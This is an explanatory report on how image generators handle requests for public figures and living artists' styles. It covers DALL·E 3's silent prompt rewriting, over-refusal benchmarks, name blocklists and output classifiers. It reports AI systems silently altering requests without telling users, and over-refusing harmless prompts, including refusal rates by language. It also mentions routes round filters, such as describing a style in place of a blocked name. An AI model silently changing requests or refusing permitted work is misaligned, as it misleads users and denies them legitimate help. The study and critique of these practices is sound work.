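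1. The chat model looked for names of specific people, and for hints about who they were. Misspelled names ("Barake Obema") counted, and so did names the model didn't recognise.
2. It replaced each name with a generic description that gave away only gender and physique. A president became a "politician", a king a "public figure" and the Pope a "religious figure".
3. It expanded the request into a detailed paragraph, adding a gender and an ethnic background for each person.
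4. It sent the new text to the image model.

A name could stay in the prompt if it would appear only as text in the picture, such as on a banner. Another line in the same instructions prohibited all pictures of public figures and required the model to recommend other ideas. The model could therefore respond to the same request with either a suggestion or an altered picture.

The instructions Willison found had a separate procedure for artists' names, which replaced each name with three adjectives, a movement and a medium. They also called for replacing the names of studios, so a request for Studio Ghibli's look was treated much like one for Scheffler's. OpenAI changed this policy in March 2025, when it permitted studio styles.

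For *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) turned 200 news headlines about eight American politicians into 400 prompts, each naming a politician. They sent these to DALL·E 3 through OpenAI's API every week from August to November 2024. After OpenAI's rewriting, only 1% of the prompts still named a politician, and most of those used J.D. Vance's surname as a first name, as in "a man named Vance". This figure covers only the text of the prompts, and a picture can show a politician whom the text doesn't name.

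### What the user loses

OpenAI published three rewrites of requests for public figures. One request was for a picture of Kim Jong Un with a ukulele on an American beach, and the rewrite replaced his name with "A political leader". This removed the joke, which depended on the man relaxing there being the ruler of one of the world's most closed countries.

A request for LeBron James as a jockey in the Kentucky Derby became one for "A professional basketball player". Part of the joke survives because most basketball players are far too big for a racehorse, but a fan of LeBron would be disappointed.

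The third user wanted Nelson Mandela in a Black Panther suit, and the chat model replaced his name with "a well-respected elderly black politician". This keeps more of the original idea, perhaps too much, since an image model could easily draw Mandela from that description. OpenAI used all three examples to illustrate this problem in early DALL·E 3. Replacing a name with a vague description spoils the picture, but the image model may still draw the person if the description is precise.

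OpenAI's two cat prompts differed only in the phrase "Picasso-inspired". The one without it, "A cat with abstract features and bright, bold colors", should still produce a cheerful abstract cat, but nothing in it specifies Picasso's style rather than Matisse's or Kandinsky's. That matters little to someone who wants a kitchen poster, but it defeats the purpose of a teacher's lesson comparing Picasso with Matisse.

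Removing the name may not help the artist much. If the "playful, rounded, textured" fox is good enough for a publisher who would otherwise have hired Scheffler, he loses the commission even though the image model never received his name.

### How often public figures came back

OpenAI tested its 2023 safeguards on public figures in two ways, neither of which covered artists' styles. In one test, the release version of DALL·E 3 produced no public figures from 500 prompts written by GPT-4. A classifier looked for faces in the pictures, GPT-4 tried to identify the faces, and people reviewed its answers. The early version had produced public figures in only 2.5% of its pictures, presumably because it had some safeguards too, so there was little room for improvement.

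The other test is more informative. OpenAI took 500 prompts from its early users, choosing ones that it had found likely to produce public figures. Most didn't ask for anyone as openly as GPT-4's prompts had. The results for the release version were:

- ChatGPT refused 33.8% of the prompts.
- The image component, which included the output classifier, refused another 29.0%.
- About 0.7% led to a picture of a public figure.
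- The remaining 36.5% or so led to pictures without one.

Refusals prevented most of the pictures of public figures. OpenAI did not report how many prompts in the last group had a name removed by rewriting, so the test can't show how much rewriting contributed. Of the prompts that produced a picture, about one in fifty still produced a picture of a public figure.

The 36.5% were also harmless only in the sense that no public figure appeared in them, so a request for Kim that produced a stranger would count as a success. That definition suited OpenAI's total ban at the time, but since the ban ended the numbers have been mainly of historical interest.

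### What happened with cartoon characters

*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) contains the best test of rewriting by itself. The researchers gave Playground v2.5, an open-weight image model, the name of each of 50 popular fictional characters, including Mario, Batman and Elsa. Then they had GPT-4 rewrite the names using instructions that users had extracted from DALL·E, and gave the rewritten prompts to the same model.

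The researchers used another model, GPT-4V, to check whether each picture showed the character. On a sample of 200 pictures, its answers matched the majority of six human judges 82.5% of the time. The researchers ran everything three times and averaged the results.

When the prompt was the character's name, Playground produced about 30 of the 50 characters. It still produced about 14 after the prompt was rewritten to remove the name, so rewriting was far from solving the problem.

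GPT-4's rewrite for Mario helps to explain why. It left out his name but still clearly described him, as a middle-aged man of Italian descent with a bushy moustache, a red cap, a red shirt and blue overalls. More generally, rewrites failed more often when they included words that tend to appear beside the character's name in picture captions. Failed rewrites contained an average of 0.67 of each character's five most closely associated words, compared with 0.39 for successful ones.

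He and colleagues then added *negative prompts*, which list things the picture should not contain. An image model of this kind starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At each step it makes one prediction based on the prompt and another based on the negative prompt, then moves towards the first and away from the second. The table gives the average number of characters, out of 50, that GPT-4V detected.

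| Prompt | No negative prompt | Character's name as negative prompt | Name plus ten associated keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character's name | 30.3 | 23.7 | 20.7 |
| Rewritten description | 14.3 | 7.7 | 4.3 |

Negative prompts alone were less effective than rewriting alone, but the two worked well together. Rewriting removes Mario's name from the prompt, and the negative prompt then makes the model less likely to draw the red cap and moustache that the description would otherwise bring back. On three other image models, the combination reduced the count from between 25 and 34 characters to fewer than five. It was less effective on a video model, where the count fell from 28 to 11.

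To use this method, a service has to know which character to put in the negative prompt. That is easy when the user types "Mario" and harder when the user types "video game plumber". For the most part, He and colleagues assumed that the service could work it out. They couldn't try their negative prompts on DALL·E 3, because OpenAI did not let users set them.

The researchers also scored how well the pictures matched what users wanted, and the combination slightly raised that score, from 0.75 to 0.81. But they scored only general traits, such as whether a picture for someone who wanted Mickey Mouse showed a cartoon mouse. A different cartoon mouse would score as well as Mickey, and any politician with a ukulele would score as well as Kim.

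### Whether faces and styles behave like characters

The tests by He and colleagues included neither real faces nor artists' styles, so the results probably overstate how often a real face would still be recognizable after rewriting. Mario is largely a costume, which a few words can describe, but it is much harder to describe a face well enough to pick out one person. In the audit by Greene and colleagues, OpenAI's rewriting replaced Tim Walz's name with "a Caucasian male politician", which fits thousands of men. Rewriting should work less well for people with a very distinctive look, and Kim's haircut may put him in that group.

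Styles are different because the rewriter is meant to keep part of what the rule forbids. The DALL·E 3 instructions told the chat model to choose adjectives that "capture key aspects of the style". The better it does this, the closer the fox gets to Scheffler's work. If the image model was trained on only a few of an artist's pictures, a good description might produce a closer imitation than the artist's name.

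Failures are also harder to count. People can usually agree on whether a picture shows Mario, but a fox can look slightly or very much like one of Scheffler's. Putting "Axel Scheffler" in the negative prompt might push the picture away from his style, but also away from friendly picture-book foxes in general, which most of these users want.

### From written instructions to training

OpenAI has since moved from telling a chat model how to replace names to training a model to turn unacceptable requests into acceptable ones, as in the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the training method, which comes from OpenAI's work on text. The model first learns to reason about written policies. It then practises answering, and is rewarded for helpful answers and penalised for unsafe ones, more heavily when the harm is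 more serious. It can also be rewarded for helping indirectly, so offering a safe alternative should score better than a flat refusal.

OpenAI tested thinking mode against the ordinary "instant" mode on 3,112 prompts it had designed to produce forbidden pictures. Before filtering, an automated grader found that 22.0% of instant-mode pictures broke OpenAI's policies, compared with 6.7% in thinking mode. OpenAI credits the lower rate to the new training. With the filters, about 99% of results were safe in both modes.

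That is a large improvement, but the figures cover all of OpenAI's policy areas, and OpenAI gave no separate result for real people or artists' styles. Safe transformation may be less useful for those requests. Removing the blood can make a violent scene acceptable and still leave the user most of the picture. But a fake photograph of a politician taking a bribe becomes acceptable only if either the politician or the bribe is removed, and then it isn't the picture the user wanted. The user may well prefer a clear refusal.

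A service can also avoid needless changes by generating the picture before deciding whether to rewrite the prompt. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes a model that checks both the prompt and the picture. The model rewrites the prompt only if the picture is unsafe, and it tries to preserve the user's idea.

A similar model could leave Kim in a cartoon and rewrite the prompt only when the picture might pass for a news photograph. The researchers designed theirs for things like violence, weapons and harmful stereotypes, so nobody knows how well it would work on likenesses. The service would also have to pay to generate every picture it discarded.

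### When the rewrite changes the meaning

OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that rewriting "may alter the meaning of the prompt". In one example, adding the word "Japanese" to a description of an old man reading in a park changed the park as well as the man. In another, a user asked for tiny potato kings ruling over a land of potatoes, and the rewrite added two human citizens, one of them a middle-aged Filipino man. These changes came from OpenAI's efforts to show a wider range of people, not from removing names, but the chat model did both in the same step.

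Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured how hidden rewriting affects people's results. In their first experiment, almost 1,900 people each made at least ten attempts to reproduce a target picture. Some used the older DALL·E 2, and others used DALL·E 3, either with rewriting mostly suppressed or with GPT-4 rewriting their prompts without their knowledge. People got closer to the target with DALL·E 3 than with DALL·E 2, but hidden rewriting removed 58% of that advantage. In the second experiment, a similar number of people designed logos from a short brief. Rewriting made the results about 3% better, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

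Together, the two experiments suggest who would suffer from name removal, although neither was about forbidden names. Someone who types Greg Rutkowski's name to get a polished dragon is in much the same position as the logo designers, because many different pictures would do. Someone who wants Kim himself, or a recognisable pastiche of Scheffler, needs a particular likeness or style. Rewriting therefore does little harm to the many people who use an artist's name as a shortcut, but it seriously hampers satirists and teachers, who usually have the best reasons for using a name.

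Google had a more public failure in February 2024. Its Gemini chatbot drew racially diverse groups when users asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era, and added non-white people to pictures of the American Founding Fathers, MobileSyrup reported. Google soon paused the feature, Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*.

Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people. A user who asks for football players, for example, probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Gemini had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

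The Gemini case shows what can happen when a company applies a rule that suits most requests to all of them, but it isn't direct evidence against rewriting, because Raghavan did not say that Gemini rewrote users' prompts. Removing names could make this kind of mistake more likely, because a name often determines the period and the person's appearance. The DALL·E 3 instructions required the chat model to remove real people's names and also to vary the ethnicity and gender of the people in its pictures. Under both rules, a request for George Washington crossing the Delaware could become a request for an unnamed public figure who might look nothing like him.

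### Whether to tell the user

The DALL·E 3 instructions told the chat model to "Silently modify" requests that mentioned real people, even if the user had asked it not to change anything. The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* called this "essentially a stealth moderation system".

Developers could at least see the changes. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a guide for customers who used DALL·E 3 through its cloud service, explains that the service returned the rewritten prompt with the picture. But developers could not turn rewriting off. In *Why does the image generating API with DALL-E3 censor and replace names?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer who wanted a picture of Albert Einstein describes telling the system to use the prompt "AS-IS". The system still changed "Albert Einstein" to "scientist", which the developer said made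 the result "completely useless". ChatGPT had drawn Einstein for the same developer.

Removing a name is more likely to mislead users when the person's face is less familiar. Almost anyone would notice that Einstein was missing, but a teacher who asks for the physicist Lise Meitner and receives an anonymous woman in a laboratory may put the picture on a slide with Meitner's name underneath. Similarly, a user who doesn't know that the service removed Scheffler's name might share the fox as "Scheffler style", attaching his name to a picture that doesn't properly imitate his style.

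When an image generator removes a name from a prompt, a short note such as "I described the style instead of using the artist's name" would take almost no effort to add and would let the user decide whether the picture was still useful. A company that would be embarrassed to show such a note should probably reconsider the rewrite. There are some arguments for making the change silently. Most users mean no harm, and many would rather have a slightly different picture than a lecture about policy. A note also shows people who want to get round the rule that they could try describing the person instead. But these people will usually notice that the person they asked for is missing, and users extracted the DALL·E 3 instructions just by asking for them.

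Notices to individual users can't show whether a service treats some people's names differently from others'. Jacob Shapiro, one of the researchers behind the 2024 election audit, points out in Princeton SPIA's *Moderating Text-to-Image Content* that companies "may not disclose their policies, and have no obligation to do so". He recommends regular public-interest audits of the most popular services. His team compared the meaning of each prompt before and after OpenAI's rewriting and found only small differences between politicians, which is mildly reassuring about political bias, at least in how OpenAI rewrote those prompts.

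Such audits may now be harder. Greene and colleagues could compare the two versions because OpenAI returned the rewritten text, but Microsoft now tells customers that existing DALL·E 3 deployments no longer work. OpenAI did not say in its system card for Images 2.0 whether thinking mode notifies users when it has transformed a request. Users can read a safer text answer from ChatGPT and see what is missing, but if they receive a safer picture, they may assume that the image model misunderstood.

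## Refusing before anything is drawn

A refusal gives the user less than a rewrite does, but the user is less likely to think the service misunderstood the request. Someone who asks for a Scheffler fox gets no picture, and a teacher who asks for Lise Meitner doesn't get a picture of a stranger labelled with her name. Refusing early also saves the company the cost of generating a picture it would have to discard. However, the service has to judge the picture from words alone. In 2023 OpenAI gave the example of "red liquid", which sounds innocent in a prompt but can look just like blood in the picture.

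### A string, a sentence or a conversation

The three main ways to refuse early differ mostly in how much text they take into account.

A blocklist rejects prompts that contain particular words or names. Nvidia described one in *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), a paper on its video-generating models. The software reduces each word of the prompt to its dictionary form, so that "stabbed" and "stabbing" both become "stab", and rejects the whole prompt if anything matches a fixed list. Because this check ignores the meaning of the sentence, Nvidia also uses a language model to check more complicated prompts. A list that included "Axel Scheffler" would stop a request for a fox in his style, but also a request for a poster advertising a talk by him.

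A prompt classifier usually judges one message at a time, scoring how likely it is to break a rule. The company chooses the score at which the service refuses. If the training examples include descriptions of artists, the classifier can learn to catch phrases such as "the man who drew the Gruffalo". But classifiers depend on large prepared sets of examples and handle unfamiliar material poorly, according to *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark for testing image generators' safety. A company that changes its rule may need to collect new examples and retrain the classifier.

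A chat model trained to decline can use the whole conversation. Suppose a user asks who illustrated *The Gruffalo*, gets the answer, and then writes "Lovely, draw me a fox the way he would." That last message contains no name and hardly any description, so a blocklist would miss it, as would most classifiers given only that message. A chat model should catch it. It can also infer that the poster for Scheffler's talk doesn't require imitating his work. But chat models are less predictable than blocklists, and may refuse a request on one attempt and produce a picture for the same request on the next.

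Some newer filters use a language model as the classifier. They give it the company's written policy and have it judge whether a request complies. The company can then change the rule by editing the policy, though *T2I-RiskyPrompt* warns that the policy needs careful wording. OpenAI seems to have moved this way in 2026. In April, its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) described the first check on a request as a set of text classifiers, and by September OpenAI was using language models for it. Blocklists are still in use too. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) mentions adjusting them after outside testers had looked for weaknesses.

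### What the chat model's refusals added

In March 2025, OpenAI published figures for 4o image generation that show both the benefit and the drawback of refusing. It compared two set-ups on the same test prompts. In the first, the service could block a prompt or a finished picture. In the second, the chat model could also refuse before calling the image tool. The table gives the share of unsafe results and over-refusals in each set-up.

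| Test prompts | Unsafe results, filters only | Unsafe results, with chat refusals | Over-refusal, filters only | Over-refusal, with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From human testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Written by computer | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Reflecting real use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

These figures cover all of OpenAI's policy areas together, and OpenAI gave no separate result for artists' styles or public figures.

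On the human testers' prompts, the chat model's refusals removed about a third of the unsafe results but more than doubled over-refusal. The trade-off was worse on the computer-written prompts, where over-refusal rose by almost seven percentage points and unsafe results fell by only 0.6. On prompts reflecting real use, the refusals barely changed either.

The results differ so much mainly because the prompts do. The human testers were trying to get past the system's safeguards, and OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into an automatic test. Even the acceptable requests in such conversations tend to come close to breaking a rule, so a cautious chat model will refuse many of them. The computer-written conversations tested each part of the policy and probably had the same effect. Ordinary users mostly want images such as birthday cards and logos, which give the chat model no reason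 to refuse. OpenAI also describes the real-use set as text prompts, whereas the other two sets contained conversations, so the chat model may have had less context for the real-use prompts.

Oddly, the realistic prompts led to more unsafe results than the prompts designed to cause trouble, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. The realistic set drew examples from different safety categories, so 7.1% is probably not the share of all ChatGPT pictures that broke the rules.

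The real-use figures are the better guide to how often a typical user is mistakenly refused. A political cartoonist may be mistakenly refused much more often, because a request for Kim Jong-un riding a missile is closer to prompts about violent, abusive or hateful imagery than to a request for a birthday card. On 1,266 human-curated prompts about such imagery, the chat model's refusals cut unsafe results from 8.6% to 4.8% but raised over-refusal from 8.3% to 20.5%.

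The table may understate how much a refusal matters for artists' styles. It shows what the chat model added to filters that already caught most bad pictures, and early and late checks often catch the same requests. If no filter can recognise Scheffler's style in a finished picture, preventing imitations of it depends mostly on the refusal.

Over-refusal is measured against the service's own policy, so refusing the Scheffler fox would count as a success. Refusing Kim and his ukulele was correct in 2023 but became an over-refusal in March 2025, although the picture was the same. A low over-refusal rate therefore shows that a service follows its rules, which shouldn't reassure a critic who thinks those rules are too strict.

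Neither of OpenAI's 2026 system cards gives an over-refusal rate, so outsiders can't tell whether over-refusal has fallen. The Sora 2 card has more relevant figures, with over-refusal of 2.4% for sexual content involving someone's likeness and 1.3% for political persuasion. But OpenAI measured these rates at the check on finished videos, so they leave out requests the service refused earlier.

### Harmless prompts that services refuse

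*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the main independent test of over-refusal in image generation. It contains 4,600 prompts that sound harmful but are not, such as a request for a tutorial on using fireworks "to destroy infrastructure in Minecraft". It also includes 1,785 harmful prompts for comparison.

A language model wrote most of the harmless prompts by adapting questions that tend to make chatbots refuse. The researchers then removed any that seemed harmful and kept those that another model often rejected. This makes the test deliberately hard, so its refusal rates are a poor guide to everyday use but are better for comparing services.

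| Service | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 29.1% | 48.6% |
| DALL·E 3 through OpenAI's API | 18.5% | 57.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% |

Services that responded more safely to harmful prompts generally refused more harmless ones too. The rank correlation between the two was 0.898, where 1 would mean that ranking the services by safety and by over-refusal gave the same order. Cheng and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off, but their results show that a company can improve on both. DALL·E 3 through the API refused more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones than Imagen 3.

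The most interesting comparison is between DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT and DALL·E 3 through the API, because they are different products built on the same image model. Cheng and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT applied stricter filtering for the general public. For prompts about individuals' private information, ChatGPT refused 88% of the harmless ones and 93% of the harmful ones, so its refusals depended little on whether a prompt was harmful. The API refused 7.5% of the harmless prompts and 55% of the harmful ones.

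This result supports only limited conclusions. The privacy prompts include requests such as "James Bond's DMV record", which ask for sensitive-sounding documents rather than portraits of politicians. OpenAI also banned DALL·E 3 from depicting any public figure, so if some harmless prompts involved real people, refusing them may have been correct by OpenAI's standards. OpenAI has since replaced the model.

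Some refusals look like reactions to single words. ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless prompts about illegal activities but only 67% of the harmful ones. For example, it refused a prompt for a video game scene about smuggling heroin but accepted one for a realistic picture of people in a warehouse planning the same crime.

The benchmark has no category for artists' styles, but one could be added. Cheng and colleagues demonstrated how to adapt the benchmark by changing their instructions to fit a stricter copyright rule, under which a service may use only works whose authors have died. The harmless prompts then featured Van Gogh and Mozart. The researchers report no refusal rates for this version, but a company with a living-artist rule could use the same method to measure how often it wrongly refuses requests for Van Gogh's style.

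The evidence is better for political subjects. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) sent the same everyday prompts to three systems in 15 languages, with each prompt naming a country or region. The prompts for each place included 20 political ones, including one for an opposition politician. In January 2025, DALL·E 3 refused 72% of the political requests about China in Chinese, 66% of those about Taiwan, 52% of those about Ukraine in Ukrainian and 50% of those about Russia in Russian. The rate for English-speaking places was under 17%.

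Urman and colleagues changed the language and the place together, so their results don't show which one caused the refusals, or which filter was responsible. A request for a generic Chinese leader might produce someone who looks like Xi Jinping, and the check for public figures would then block the image. Whatever the cause, a teacher in Taipei would have had a much harder time illustrating a civics lesson than one in Sydney.

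The problem seems to have shrunk, though over-refusal persists in some newer models. In spring 2026 Google's Imagen 4 refused none of the prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 refused at most 20% in any category, without large differences between places. But *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes, found that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, including 44% of those about race, while OpenAI's GPT Image 2 did so for 0.3%. Nano Banana 2 refused every attempt at one neutral prompt about the "social and cultural outlook" of Persian people.

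A mistaken refusal can be insulting. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Jang recalled that OpenAI's model used to refuse requests such as "make this person's eyes look more Asian". These refusals implied that looking Asian was offensive, which nobody at OpenAI had intended.

### When the trigger is a name

In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT ended conversations when certain names came up. The names included David Mayer, the Australian mayor Brian Hood, the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, and the television presenter David Faber. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traced the problem to a hard-coded text filter. Nothing indicates that OpenAI's image tools used the same list, but a blocklist of artists or politicians could fail in the same ways.

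The list probably began with Hood. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he went to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the misconduct. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley. Ars Technica thinks similar complaints explain most of the other names, but Mark Walters, who sued OpenAI for defamation, was not blocked. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* describes the blocks as a way to avoid "nuisance threats".

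A list of blocked names can't distinguish between people who share a name. When ChatGPT blocked the name David Mayer, which hundreds or even thousands of people may have, a teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used it to sort a class list. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and removed the block. An image service could easily make the same error. If it blocked the name of the living photographer Alex Webb, a parent couldn't use it to make a birthday card for a different Alex Webb who is turning six. Blocking surnames alone would be worse, since a block on "Scheffler" meant for the illustrator Axel Scheffler would also affect requests about the golfer Scottie Scheffler.

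A filter can also miss a name because of how it is spelled. Reducing words to their dictionary forms, as Nvidia does, won't turn "Axel Shefler" into "Axel Scheffler", and Kim Jong-un's name is written in different scripts in Korean, Russian and Arabic. Looser matching catches more variants but also blocks more requests that name someone else.

It may be better to check what the chat model writes than what the user types. ChatGPT's name filter worked on replies, and 404 Media reported that it still triggered when a user asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" backwards. The Decoder reported that DALL·E 3's chat model translated foreign-language requests into English before writing the prompt. If a chat model keeps the name and spells it correctly, a list of blocked names needs fewer entries when it is applied to the model's prompt. It still can't distinguish between people who share a name.

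Lists also go out of date. Hood settled his dispute in April 2023, but ChatGPT was still blocking his name in December 2024. Turley (2024) says in *Ghosted by ChatGPT* that his own name was blocked for more than a year. A list of living artists needs constant updating because artists die and new ones become well known. A list of public figures under 18 would be wrong about somebody almost every week. Chat models can be out of date too, and may treat an artist who died last month as living unless they look the artist up.

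Other people can exploit a known blocklist. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, showed that ChatGPT stopped when someone uploaded a picture of a maths problem with "David Mayer" written faintly on it. An illustrator could conceivably put a blocked name on all their pictures so that services refuse to edit them.

### Ted Rall's disappearance

The American political cartoonist Ted Rall is the kind of person a living-artist rule is meant to protect, but he hated it when ChatGPT stopped answering questions about him. In *I Have Been Un-personed by ChatGPT*, Rall describes how the chatbot first invented a trip to Uganda and a feud with his best friend. After he wrote about this in the *Wall Street Journal* under the headline "ChatGPT Libeled Me. Should I Sue?", ChatGPT answered questions about him with "I'm unable to produce a response."

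When Rall tried indirect questions, ChatGPT credited his 1995 and 2000 Robert F. Kennedy awards to two other cartoonists, left him out of the finalists for the 1996 Pulitzer Prize, and named a children's author as the writer of his best-known book. He asked OpenAI for an explanation and got no reply. His theory that a nervous executive saw the headline is a reasonable guess. The wrong answers are weaker evidence of what the filter did, because ChatGPT was already making things up about him before the block.

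All of this concerned text, but it shows how a block can hurt the person it covers. Rall sells cartoons and books, and he worried about losing customers who looked him up and found nothing. A block on imitating his cartoons would do him much less damage than a block on his name, which could also stop a bookshop from making a poster for his next signing. The company should therefore block a name only when the prompt also asks for that person's style. A simple list of names can't make that distinction, so the company would need a classifier or a chat model.

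### Telling the user why

When a generator blocks a request silently, the user gets an error message, a black rectangle or nothing. "There was an error generating a response" sounds like a technical fault, so people try again or invent explanations. 404 Media counted five threads about David Mayer on a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories. Silent blocks also make mistakes last longer, because users who don't know they were refused can't report that the refusal was wrong.

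Even a refusal that mentions policy can leave people unsure what they did wrong. In a thread on OpenAI's forum called *GPT 4o image generation Hitting the "content policies" restrictions on literally EVERYTHING*, a paying user complained that image generation had stopped working properly. Another user read the conversation and saw that the request was for a picture "in the style of Alex Webb". They explained the living-artist rule and suggested describing a street scene with layered composition, dramatic lighting and deep shadows. The first user was grateful for the explanation, which ChatGPT could have given in one sentence.

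Services have some reasons to explain less. An explanation, like a note about a rewrite, can help people get round the rule, and the grateful user planned to "be more specific" when imitating styles in future. When a person has opted out of being depicted, a detailed explanation might draw attention to someone who wanted privacy. Deccan Herald quotes an OpenAI spokesperson saying that ChatGPT may withhold information about people for that reason. But a service can tell users that it won't depict somebody without revealing why the person objected. For styles, the workaround is so obvious that hiding the rule mostly inconveniences honest users.

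When a user asks for a living artist's style, the best response is usually to offer a description of the style in place of the artist's name. The picture would be much the same as if the system had rewritten the prompt itself, so Scheffler may still lose a commission, but the user can see the change and turn it down. That matters because the alternative is often not what the user wanted. When Cheng and colleagues had a language model reword harmless prompts about illegal activities, ChatGPT's refusals fell from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the new prompts kept the original meaning.

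Replacing a name with a description is much less useful when the request is for a public figure, as when a rewrite turned Kim Jong-un into an unnamed leader. If the rule is about how images are used, the service can keep Kim in the picture and offer to change whatever caused the refusal, for instance by drawing a cartoon instead of a fake news photograph.

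## Checking the finished picture

A request for an unnamed "political leader" can produce a picture that looks like Kim Jong-un, and a request for a friendly fox can produce one very like Axel Scheffler's. Checks on the prompt will usually miss these cases, so a service that wants to catch them has to inspect the finished picture with an output classifier.

### From a small classifier to a reasoning monitor

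OpenAI described DALL·E 3's output classifier for "racy" pictures in detail, but not the one for public figures. The "racy" classifier used CLIP, an existing model, to turn each picture into a list of numbers representing its contents. A much smaller model then turned those numbers into a score for how likely the picture was to break the rule.

Most of the work on the classifier went into its training examples. OpenAI first labelled each picture by running a text filter on its prompt, but many labels were wrong because unsafe prompts often produced harmless pictures. It then checked 1,024 pictures by hand to choose a cut-off for a Microsoft image-moderation service, and used that service to correct the labels. The classifier also missed pictures with only one small offensive area, so OpenAI pasted racy pictures over a fifth of the area of harmless ones. It pasted harmless patches into other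 pictures so that the classifier would not just learn to spot pasting.

With these and a few other changes, the classifier's recall on early users' pictures rose from 73.5% to 93.9%. Of 64 especially hard pictures, it caught 50, up from one. False alarms on a separate test fell from 22.3% to 10.4%.

The labelling problem would be worse for a classifier of living artists' styles. A prompt that names Scheffler doesn't guarantee a Scheffler-like picture, and there is no obvious equivalent of Microsoft's service to correct the labels.

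Classifiers of this kind sort pictures into classes that the developer fixed in advance, as *SafeVision* (2025) explains of older image filters. The reasoning monitor that OpenAI introduced in March 2025 works from content policies instead. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) presents a similar model that takes a picture and a written policy as input, so whether a picture passes can depend on the policy.

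A model that reasons directly from a policy is flexible, but classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it, according to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, which covers a related model for text. Reasoning is also slow and takes a lot of compute. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* says that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. To reduce this load for subjects such as biology, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the relevant material to the reasoning model.

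Good results in one policy area may not carry over to another. *SingGuard* (2026) compares filters given only the picture. It uses the F1 score, which combines recall with *precision*, the share of flagged pictures that break the rule. The best filter averaged 0.91 out of 1. An older one, LlamaGuard3-Vision, scored 0.19 on violence and almost zero on weapons. The tests covered pornography, hateful memes, weapons, crime scenes and violence, but had no category for likenesses or artists' styles.

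### What the checks caught in Images 2.0

In its April 2026 tests of Images 2.0, OpenAI measured the prompt check and the image check separately on the same rule-breaking pictures. To identify these, an automated grader judged every picture ten times and took the consensus. It found 685 rule-breaking pictures among 3,112 in instant mode. Thinking mode turns many bad requests into harmless ones, so it produced too few rule-breaking pictures at first. OpenAI ran the prompts again and ended with 464 among 6,944. These figures cover all policy areas together.

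| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking pictures | 685 | 464 |
| Image check caught | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Prompt check caught | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Only the prompt check caught | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| At least one check caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Both checks missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

Two checks are most useful together when they make different mistakes. In instant mode, the image check missed 12.7% of the bad pictures and the prompt check missed 22.8%. If their errors were independent, both checks would have missed the same 2.9%, or about 20 pictures. In fact, both missed 27. The prompt check caught 78% of the pictures that the image check caught, but only 69% of those it missed. Some cases were apparently hard for both, perhaps because the policy was unclear about them. Still, the difference is only seven pictures, and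 chance could explain much of it.

The same calculation for thinking mode gives 23.1% of 52.2%, or 12.0%, which would be 56 pictures. The checks missed 58, so their errors were very nearly independent.

Both checks had much lower recall in thinking mode, but users saw bad pictures at a similar rate in both modes. Bad pictures that got past both checks made up about 0.9% of all pictures in instant mode and 0.8% in thinking mode. Thinking mode had presumably already dealt with the most obvious requests, so the remaining bad pictures were harder to recognise. A company that judged its filters by recall alone would wrongly conclude that thinking mode was less safe.

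The recall figures depend on a grader that was also a model, so the 685 exclude any bad pictures it missed. If the image check tends to miss the same kinds of pictures, its true recall is lower than 87.3%. Recall also doesn't count acceptable pictures that are wrongly blocked, so a filter that blocked every picture would get a perfect score. OpenAI didn't report how many of the other 2,427 instant-mode pictures, which the grader rated acceptable, the checks would have blocked.

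### Images 2.5 and pictures of real people

In September 2026, OpenAI reported how many test prompts for Images 2.5 ended in a safe picture, a block, or an unsafe picture that the user would have seen. The table compares Sunburst, one of the two models in the release, with Images 2.0 on the same prompts.

| Policy area | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Unsafe picture shown, Images 2.0 |
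|---|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
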